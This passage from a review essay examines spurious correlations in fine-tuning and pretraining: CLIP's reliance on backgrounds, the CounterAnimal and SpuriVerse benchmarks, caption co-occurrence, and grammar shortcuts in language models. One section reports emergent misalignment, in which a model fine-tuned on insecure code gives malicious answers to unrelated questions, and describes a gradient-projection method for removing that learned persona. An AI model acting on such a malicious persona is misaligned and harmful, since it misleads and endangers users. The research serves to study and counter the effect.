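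These results are encouraging for anyone who can choose their fine-tuning data, because they show that changing the data can reduce total bias, which is what a user cares about. They don't show how much of the original −0.46 came from pretraining, because the fine-tuning data have a strong gender link of their own at 20%, and moving to 40% weakens that link whatever the source model had learned.

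Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, where balanced data removed the bias once all layers could train, but not the face experiment, where a link between gender and age persisted after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images. The two groups also ask slightly different questions. Salman and colleagues look for any sensitivity beyond that of a model with an unbiased source, while Wang and Russakovsky look for a large reduction, which can occur without the bias disappearing.

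### Failures of extrapolation and biased data

Pretraining helped on HANS but did little on PAWS, and it gave Sagawa and colleagues' networks good bird features without stopping them from relying on the water in the background. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose a rule for when to expect pretraining to help. It can help when a model fails to extrapolate to something its training data lacked. For example, a model trained on daytime photographs may fail at night, and the pretraining data may have included night photographs. Pretraining alone can't fix failures caused by a bias in the fine-tuning data, which can occur even when the new data contain nothing unfamiliar. The reversed collection of cows and camels is such a case, because it has only familiar combinations in different proportions.

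Their theorem covers logistic regression, with training inputs that all lie in a subspace *W*<sub>ref</sub> and a loss that has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data, and the second is the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to those data. In the yellow-square example, the data alone determine the weights on the animal and the background, so no source model can stop a biased dataset from putting weight on the background. The weight on the third number comes entirely from pretraining. This is the surviving reliance that Salman and colleagues described, but it can also help. If the third number measured darkness instead of a yellow square, a sensible inherited weight could make the model work at night.

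This proof has a narrow scope. It requires the loss to have a minimum, which is true only if no linear rule classifies every training example correctly, but large networks usually fit all of their training examples. It also assumes that training runs to convergence and that the inputs are fixed. In a deep network, pretraining changes the features, which affects how quickly the model can learn the core feature from the examples it has. The theorem therefore can't account for the kind of help that Tu and colleagues found.

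Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary data would predict. The prediction is based on models trained from scratch, which tend to fall on a line when their accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data. If models trained from scratch that get 80% on ordinary data usually get 60% on shifted data, a pretrained model that gets 80% and 65% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

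Researchers made four altered versions of ImageNet. In two, the test images had no features absent from training, but either a colour tint that had matched the label in training no longer did, or the classes appeared in different proportions. In the other two, the test images had random tints or were upside down, neither of which occurred in training. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness in the first pair and a good deal in the second. This held for two pretrained models and three fine-tuning methods.

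The pattern is less clear on natural data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge which pictures in three ImageNet test sets could have come from ImageNet itself. On sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more with the pictures that couldn't have come from ImageNet than with those that could. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of similar photographs, it helped with neither kind. The best of 55 pretrained models, some very large, had an effective robustness of only 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that these pictures are simply harder. That may be right, but if so, we can't learn much about either kind of failure from this test set.

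Effective robustness also deliberately excludes any gain on shifted data that higher accuracy on ordinary data would predict. Pretraining can therefore raise accuracy on both kinds of data and still leave the model with zero effective robustness. In this sense, a claim that pretraining "does not help" with biased data means only that it doesn't help more than the higher accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

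HANS is an awkward case for the rule. The failure looks like one of biased data, since MultiNLI contains examples like those in HANS, yet pretraining raised accuracy from 50% to as much as 77%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as consistent with their view, because the models generalize from a small number of counterexamples. That description is reasonable, but if such generalization counts as extrapolation, it becomes hard to tell the two kinds of failure apart in advance. The dog and cat experiment of Lim and colleagues, where pretraining shifted a network's predictions from fur colour towards the animal, raises the same difficulty. The rule seems safest when counterexamples are very scarce, or when the pretrained features don't make the core feature much easier to learn.

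The practical advice to combine pretraining with balanced data holds up better. If the two fix different failures, using both should fix more, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this with satellite images. The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and accuracy was poor in regions with few training images. Pretraining and last-layer retraining each helped, mostly on different images, and combining them corrected most of the images that either corrected alone.

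They also fine-tuned a CLIP model to recognize blond hair from just 64 pictures. Half were CelebA photographs of women, and the rest were copies with the hair edited to the opposite class, so only hair colour distinguished the two classes. This model was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and it was also accurate on men, who weren't in the 64 pictures. A network trained from scratch on such pairs needed far more of them to reach comparable accuracy. Pretraining allowed the model to extrapolate from women to men, and the edited pairs ensured that it relied on hair colour when it did.

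### Planted correlations in language-model training

Developers now fine-tune language models on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. The spurious feature can then be a property of the answers the model learns to write, such as a date or a tone, and not only a property of the input.

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious features in the training data for three Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with two methods that also learn from bad ones. DPO (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) uses single answers marked as good or bad. In some datasets, the good answers contained an irrelevant word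 or date that the bad ones lacked. In others, the good answers covered an unnaturally narrow range. Either 10% or 90% of the data had the planted pattern.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three models, with 10% and then 90% of the data affected.

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: good answers contain a certain word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
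| Arithmetic: all answers from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Reading: good answers contain a certain word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Reading: good answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Reading: answers only in the last 70% of the passage | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Reading: the good answer is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

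The planted words and dates made almost no difference. The large drop came from teaching the models that "no answer" is always the good answer, which is closer to teaching a different task than adding a misleading clue. A third task, following instructions about wording, was mostly uninformative because nearly all the scores in two of its three versions were close to zero.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are more robust in arithmetic and that supervised fine-tuning is better at reading comprehension. The methods do differ, but they already differ when only 10% of the data is affected, so the planted patterns probably didn't cause the differences. Supervised fine-tuning also made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003, which changes a model far less. The study didn't include a comparison with clean data or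 a test in which the planted clue pointed to a wrong answer. A model could have learned to favour answers with dates and still scored well, since adding a date to a correct answer doesn't make it wrong.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as shortcut learning. The instructions for generating the training code asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from someone with bad intentions. Every example therefore combined the task of writing insecure code with a persona, and the model learned both. The best evidence for this is a control from the original study, in which the wider misalignment did not appear when the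 same insecure code was requested for an educational purpose.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a way to remove the persona without knowing in advance what it is. They fine-tune by adding a small correction matrix Δ*W* to each of a number of weight matrices, which is roughly a sum of the gradients from all the examples. If the persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task pushes them in many different ways, the persona should dominate the sum. The strongest single component of Δ*W*, a pair of unit vectors *u* and *v*, then approximates it. They discard the correction, fine-tune again from the start, and remove that component from every gradient *g*:

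$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$$

This makes the persona's direction behave much like a direction orthogonal to the fine-tuning data in the linear case. Fine-tuning leaves whatever the pretrained model had along that direction unchanged.

In their tests, the method removed all the measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, while keeping 98% of its performance on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. They also fine-tuned a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, which shifted its answers to the right on unrelated political topics. The method cut that shift by more than half.

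Their theorem says how well *u* and *v* match the persona's true directions. If the persona's average gradient is five times as large as the task's, and the task spreads evenly over 16 directions, the product of the two overlaps is at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{5\sqrt{16}} = 0.9$$

apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The weak point is the assumption that the persona's gradient is much larger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is what makes a correlation spurious, because the pretrained model finds the persona surprising and so learns a lot from it. But a subtle slant that runs through a dataset might produce only a small gradient, and the strongest component would then belong to the task. The algorithm removes that component either way, so they advise people to look at what it represents before deciding to take it out.

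## Spurious correlations learned during pretraining, 2022–2026

The source networks that Salman and colleagues fine-tuned had learned their unwanted sensitivities from labelled pictures, but many recent models are first pretrained without task labels, on only images, captions or running text. The definition of a spurious feature used so far depends on a label, so it does not apply directly to this kind of pretraining. The nearest equivalent is a feature that often accompanies something else, so that the model treats one as evidence of the other. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe such links as dominant but not generally reliable. An umbrella usually indicates rain, for example, but people also carry umbrellas in the sun.

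### How a correlation forms without labels

CLIP learns to match images with their captions. An image network *φ* and a text network *ψ* each turn their input into a list of numbers, and the product of the two lists is a match score. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, describe the contrastive loss that CLIP minimizes. Let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be the scaled score for image *i* and caption *j*, which is their match score divided by a constant *T*. For a batch of *N* images with their captions, the loss is

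$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}-s_{ii}} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}-s_{ii}}$$

The first sum is small when each image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption matches its own image best.

Suppose a batch contains a cow on grass and a camel on sand, captioned "a cow" and "a camel", and the image network detects only the ground. If the scaled scores are 5 for the right pairs and 0 for the wrong ones, each image adds only ln(1 + *e*<sup>−5</sup>), or about 0.007, to the first sum, so recognizing the animals could hardly lower it. If the batch also contains a horse on grass, captioned "a horse", the cow picture scores equally with "a cow" and "a horse". Its term rises to about 0.70, and training rewards the network for telling the animals apart. How much CLIP relies on scenery therefore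 depends on how often scenery alone identifies the right caption.

Some pretrained models can classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cow" and choosing the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the task.

SimCLR and a similar method, Barlow Twins, use no captions. They train a network to produce similar representations of two altered crops of the same picture, so they reward any feature that the two crops share. If a photograph shows an angler holding a fish, the angler may be enough to match the crops.

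Language models predict the next word from the words before it, and captioning models also use the image. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose an animal on grass is too blurred to identify, and 95% of the captions for such pictures say "cow" and the rest "camel". A model that gives "cow" 95% has an average loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each word 50%. Minimizing the loss therefore teaches the model which things occur together, and for these data the association is correct. The association becomes spurious only when someone uses the model on data where the proportions differ.

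### Clever Hans effects in pretrained image networks

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for unintended cues in several networks pretrained without task labels. In their medical case, they trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. All the positive images came from a GitHub collection and most of the negative ones came from the NIH, much as in one of the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues built.

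The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It classified all 45 NIH test images correctly but wrongly labeled 40% of the negative GitHub images as COVID-19. The test included only 25 negative GitHub images, so the 95% confidence interval for that 40% is roughly 21% to 61%. On the GitHub images alone, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 75.2%.

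To find out whether the problem began in PubMedCLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues examined which images it represents as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two images' features and adding up the results:

$$\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

BiLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each feature's value among the regions of each image. It then multiplies the two images' shares and sums the products over all features to show how much each pair of regions contributes to the images' similarity. In two example pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images. This analysis didn't involve the classifier, so the sensitivity to text must come from PubMedCLIP itself.

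The false positives have another likely cause. The classifier's training set contained 2,552 NIH images, all negative, and 440 GitHub images, 272 of them positive. A rule that calls every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would reach a balanced accuracy of 82.1% on the test set. Training on these labels therefore favored recognizing the source. Pretraining seems to have supplied a clue, but the experiment can't show how much of the 40% is due to pretraining.

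A test with trucks better separates the two stages. Some of ImageNet's pictures of garbage trucks have a text logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of four networks to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added a logo to every test image. They also trained classifiers for 16 kinds of fish and tested them on a class-balanced set of pictures that contained people.

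| Network | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points and barely affected the other networks, although the truck labels were the same for all of them. This is good evidence that CLIP's features make text unusually easy to use, as one would expect from a network trained to match pictures with words. The fish result is less clear because pictures with people in them may simply be harder. The supervised network also lost 2.0 points on them, compared with 2.7 for CLIP, 3.6 for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins.

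The logo had almost no effect after the researchers removed the feature maps in one of CLIP's early layers that responded most to text. Accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. Repairing the pretrained network could help every later task that uses it, but the researchers tested this repair only on trucks. It would presumably reduce performance on tasks that require reading signs.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the learning algorithm. The comparison above can't establish that, because CLIP learned from image–text pairs and SimCLR from images alone, so the data differed as well as the algorithm. Their clearest evidence comes from a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which measures how far a photograph lies from photographs of defect-free products. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs,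 the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had relied on fine pixel noise that the new method smoothed away.

On the same data, the size of the drop depended on how the detector measured distance. F1, a score that accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.74 when the detector added up absolute pixel differences, from 0.92 to 0.80 with squared differences, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers. But this detector has no pretraining, and its failure hardly involves a correlation between two things, so we can infer little about CLIP from it.

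### How much CLIP relies on backgrounds

The dispute over CLIP began with *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), in which Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal, a benchmark of iNaturalist photographs covering 45 ImageNet animal classes. A "common" set shows the animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and a "counter" set shows them in less typical ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP models do consistently worse on the counter set, which Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute to the backgrounds.

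Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. They cut out each animal with a segmentation network, placed it on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. If the background caused the whole gap, the gap should disappear. For a large CLIP model it fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half remained. They suggest that the counter pictures may be harder for various other reasons.

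The 8.5-point gap that remains after cropping is better evidence than the same study's result for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an extra input. AlphaCLIP's gap was 17.0 points without the outline and 15.2 with it, but the model still receives the background, so the persistent gap doesn't show that the background is unimportant. Cropping also enlarges the animal, as it did in the camera-trap study, so part of the 6.5-point reduction may come from the change in size.

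Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to identify the cause of each mistake. Their method divides a picture into small patches and groups those that CLIP represents similarly. It then blocks CLIP's access to one group at a time and records how much the match score between image and caption falls. If the regions that matter most lie outside the animal, the method counts the mistake as background-driven.

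A smaller CLIP model got 32.1% of the common pictures and 46.6% of the counter pictures wrong. The method attributed 6.23% and 7.26% of these mistakes to the background, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures in the respective sets. By this count, the background explains only about a tenth of the gap between the sets. Across both sets, 60.4% of mistakes were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as jaguar and cheetah. Differences in viewpoint and scale probably also contributed to the gap; flamingos, for instance, stand in different poses in the two sets.

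A tenth is probably too low. If savanna in the background changes the prediction from "jaguar" to "cheetah", most of the evidence for "cheetah" may still come from the animal, and the method would count the mistake as unrelated to the background. Removing the background measures its contribution more directly, and by that measure it explains up to about two fifths of the gap. The two studies also used different CLIP models. Neither result supports attributing the whole gap to backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues add that the benchmark's division into sets depends on CLIP's own accuracy, so some gap for CLIP is built in.

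Backgrounds affect CLIP's accuracy when researchers vary them deliberately. Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR with an image editor, placing objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings. The smaller CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for three classes to more than 50 points for three others. COVAR has no control like the Mixed-Same pictures of Xiao and colleagues, so some of the average drop may come from the editing itself.

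They then altered the edited pictures further. The table gives some of the results for the same model.

| Picture | Accuracy | Mistakes driven by background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New background, mirrored | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| New background, different viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background, object at another scale | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint or the scale halved accuracy, but only the scale change made the background much more influential, plausibly because a smaller object gives the network less information. Larger models were more accurate but not clearly less dependent on backgrounds. In the largest model compared, backgrounds accounted for 17.8% of mistakes when the backgrounds were new and 32.7% after the scale change.

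### Words that occur together in captions

These studies tested CLIP's behaviour without looking at its training data. Qu and Xie connected the two using LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They counted how often 21,718 common words occurred in the captions, alone and in pairs. They then calculated each pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues had used to link words to labels.

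Suppose "witch" and "broom" each occur in one caption in a thousand. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in one caption in a million. If they occur together in one in 20,000 instead, that is 50 times as often. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio, ln 50, or about 3.9. Dividing by the individual frequencies matters because CLIP is also worse at recognizing things that are rare in its training data.

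The researchers generated 200,000 pictures that each combined an ImageNet object with something else, across the whole range of pointwise mutual information (PMI). They asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the object. Its accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. A correlation that high must be between averages over many pictures, because the model's answer to a single picture is either right or wrong. The correlation shows that the trend is very regular, but the 14-point difference is a better measure of its size.

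The image generator could have caused part of this trend, since it also learned from existing pictures and may draw unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test, pasting a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs without changing the main object. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. This is stronger evidence that unusual pairings lower accuracy. The link to the captions remains a correlation across pairs, because nobody retrained CLIP on captions with different pairings.

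The gap on the generated pictures was only slightly smaller in larger models, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 in the largest. Fine-tuning on pasted pictures cut the gap on new pasted pictures from 10 points to 1 but barely changed the gap on the generated ones. The model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects but had not improved on unusual combinations in general.

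The pattern also appeared in LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image features with a language model to answer questions about pictures. Qu and Xie trained a version using CLIP features learned from LAION-400M and calculated the average PMI of the words in each question and its answer. Accuracy was 15 points higher on the 5% of questions with the highest average PMI than on the 5% with the lowest, for questions about text in images and for open-ended questions about everyday pictures. The model was also more likely to answer "yes" correctly when the things in the question often occurred together.

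Qu and Xie plausibly attribute this to CLIP, but LLaVA's language model could also produce some of the pattern without using the image, because many of the same words appear together in the text it was trained on.

### SpuriVerse

SpuriVerse, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, covers a much wider range of associations. They didn't choose the spurious features in advance and instead worked backwards from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o:

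1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 mistakes that a spurious feature might explain, and people kept 194 of them.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets.
4. The researchers kept a question if accuracy on the two sets differed by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

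This left 124 kinds of correlation, each with its original question and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature. The table shows results for some of the 15 models tested. "Ordinary questions" are a random sample from the same source benchmarks.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
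| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.1% is the best score by a closed model. Two open models scored 37.9%, and guessing would have done better than any of them. Much of this poor performance comes from how the questions were selected. GPT-4o had already answered every original question wrongly once, so its own score of 15.3% means very little. The other models' scores show that they tend to give the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, which suggests that the associations are widely shared.

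The scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The 194 mistakes that people confirmed are 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors, though the model's own screening may have missed others. The final check was also fairly weak, so some questions may have passed by luck. Each set had ten pictures, which makes a difference of 30 points only three pictures, and just one of three models had to show it.

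The category labels are also rather broad. About a third of the 124 involve objects that usually occur together, such as ski poles and skiing. Others involve resemblance, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, which many people would call a recognition error. The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Telling the models to look out for misleading features helped. GPT-4o's score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by only about two points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on some kinds of correlation and tested them on others.

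| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original misleading questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated and ordinary, mixed | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. The rise from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data fits this explanation. But every misleading question has a tempting wrong answer, so the models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious option. That new shortcut would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious option is usually right, and Qwen's accuracy on those fell by 14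 points and Llama's by nearly 17. A test that mixed both kinds of question about the same picture could help decide between the explanations.

### Sentence structure and subject in language models

The grammar of a sentence can become a clue to its topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* with OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They took pairs of related names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and wrote sentences connecting them. Each type of relation, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The neutral wording gave no hint about the topic.

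After fine-tuning on 21,606 such sentences, the models had to complete the pairs in sentences that used either the usual pattern or a pattern from another subject area. The tests also included versions with synonyms, antonyms, random words of the right part of speech, and a paraphrase that changed the grammar. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
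|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase | 75% | 63% |

Replacing words with antonyms hardly affected the answers as long as the sentence pattern stayed the same, even though it often produced absurd questions such as "Where is Paris undefined?" Accuracy fell by about 40 points when the same names appeared in another subject's pattern. The drops were similar in the models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, so greater size didn't solve the problem. In the paper's most striking example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this was not typical, since scores with random words were low.

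This experiment shows that a language model can learn to rely on a link between grammar and subject. It doesn't show that pretraining creates the link, because the researchers put it in the fine-tuning data by pairing each grammatical pattern with only one type of relation.

Their tests of existing models are closer to real conditions but concern instruction tuning, a stage after pretraining in which a model practises following written requests. For the task of judging the sentiment of short messages, they sorted the request wordings into those a model answered correctly and those it didn't, then replaced words with synonyms. OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% in the first group and 48% in the second, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both.

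The method itself produces part of this gap, because any model that is sensitive to wording will do better on variants of requests it has already answered correctly, whatever causes the sensitivity. Shaib and colleagues say that a model relying on grammar should also do well in the first group when the words make no sense, but OLMo-2 scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. OLMo-2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the requests, and the researchers call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative. The evidence that pretraining itself creates spurious correlations is so far much stronger for image models than for language models.

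### Comparing the two stages

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which is feasible when someone suspects that one feature of one dataset is spurious. Yang and colleagues argue that annotating the possible spurious features in web-scale data is impractical. Nobody has shown that it can't be done, but the argument is convincing because the 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's study alone form about 236 million possible pairs.

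Researchers can instead search inside the trained model. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's features as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Theirs had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 were active for any picture. To estimate how much component *j* contributes to the match *y* between a picture and a caption, they multiplied its activation *a<sub>j</sub>* by the slope of the match score:

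$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

The next step was to look for components with a large contribution whose typical pictures did not fit any expected description. This found hundreds of them in CLIP, linked to words with several meanings, text in pictures and quirks of datasets. The method needs no list of groups, but someone still has to judge which components are spurious.

Dreyer and colleagues also found that zero-shot classification with captions was more robust to spurious correlations than a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features, and that such a classifier could amplify hidden shortcuts in a skin cancer task. As with the COVID-19 X-rays, the network learns the spurious feature during pretraining, and the classifier learns to rely on it from the task's labels. Retraining the last layer on balanced data may then be enough to correct this, if the network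 also represents the core feature. Zero-shot users can't do this because they have no last layer to retrain.

The least certain contrast is in how far the damage spreads. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a flaw in a pretrained model could affect all the tasks built on it. Researchers have measured inherited flaws in a handful of cases, including LLaVA and the networks of Salman and colleagues, but nobody has counted how many tasks built on a widely used model inherit a given flaw.

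| | Task labels | Pretraining | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the feature is correlated with | The label | Captions, other objects, nearby words or another crop of the same picture | Measured for CLIP and caption words, as a correlation. Argued for next-word prediction |
| Can the groups be listed in advance? | Often, once someone suspects a feature | Only for a few chosen features | Argued |
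| How to test reliance | Worst-group accuracy, new sites, conflicting cues | Edited pictures, similarity heatmaps, searches through components or known mistakes | Both sets of tests have found failures. Nobody has compared the stages on a common test |
| How many later tasks inherit it | Usually one, unless someone reuses the model | Possibly every task that uses the features | Inheritance measured in a few cases. Its extent is argued |
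| Which repairs apply | Balanced data, group DRO, last-layer retraining | Removing features from the network, cutting out backgrounds, warnings in the prompt, fine-tuning on misleading examples | Measured for each repair, mostly on a few tasks. That a repair to the pretrained model helps all later tasks is argued |
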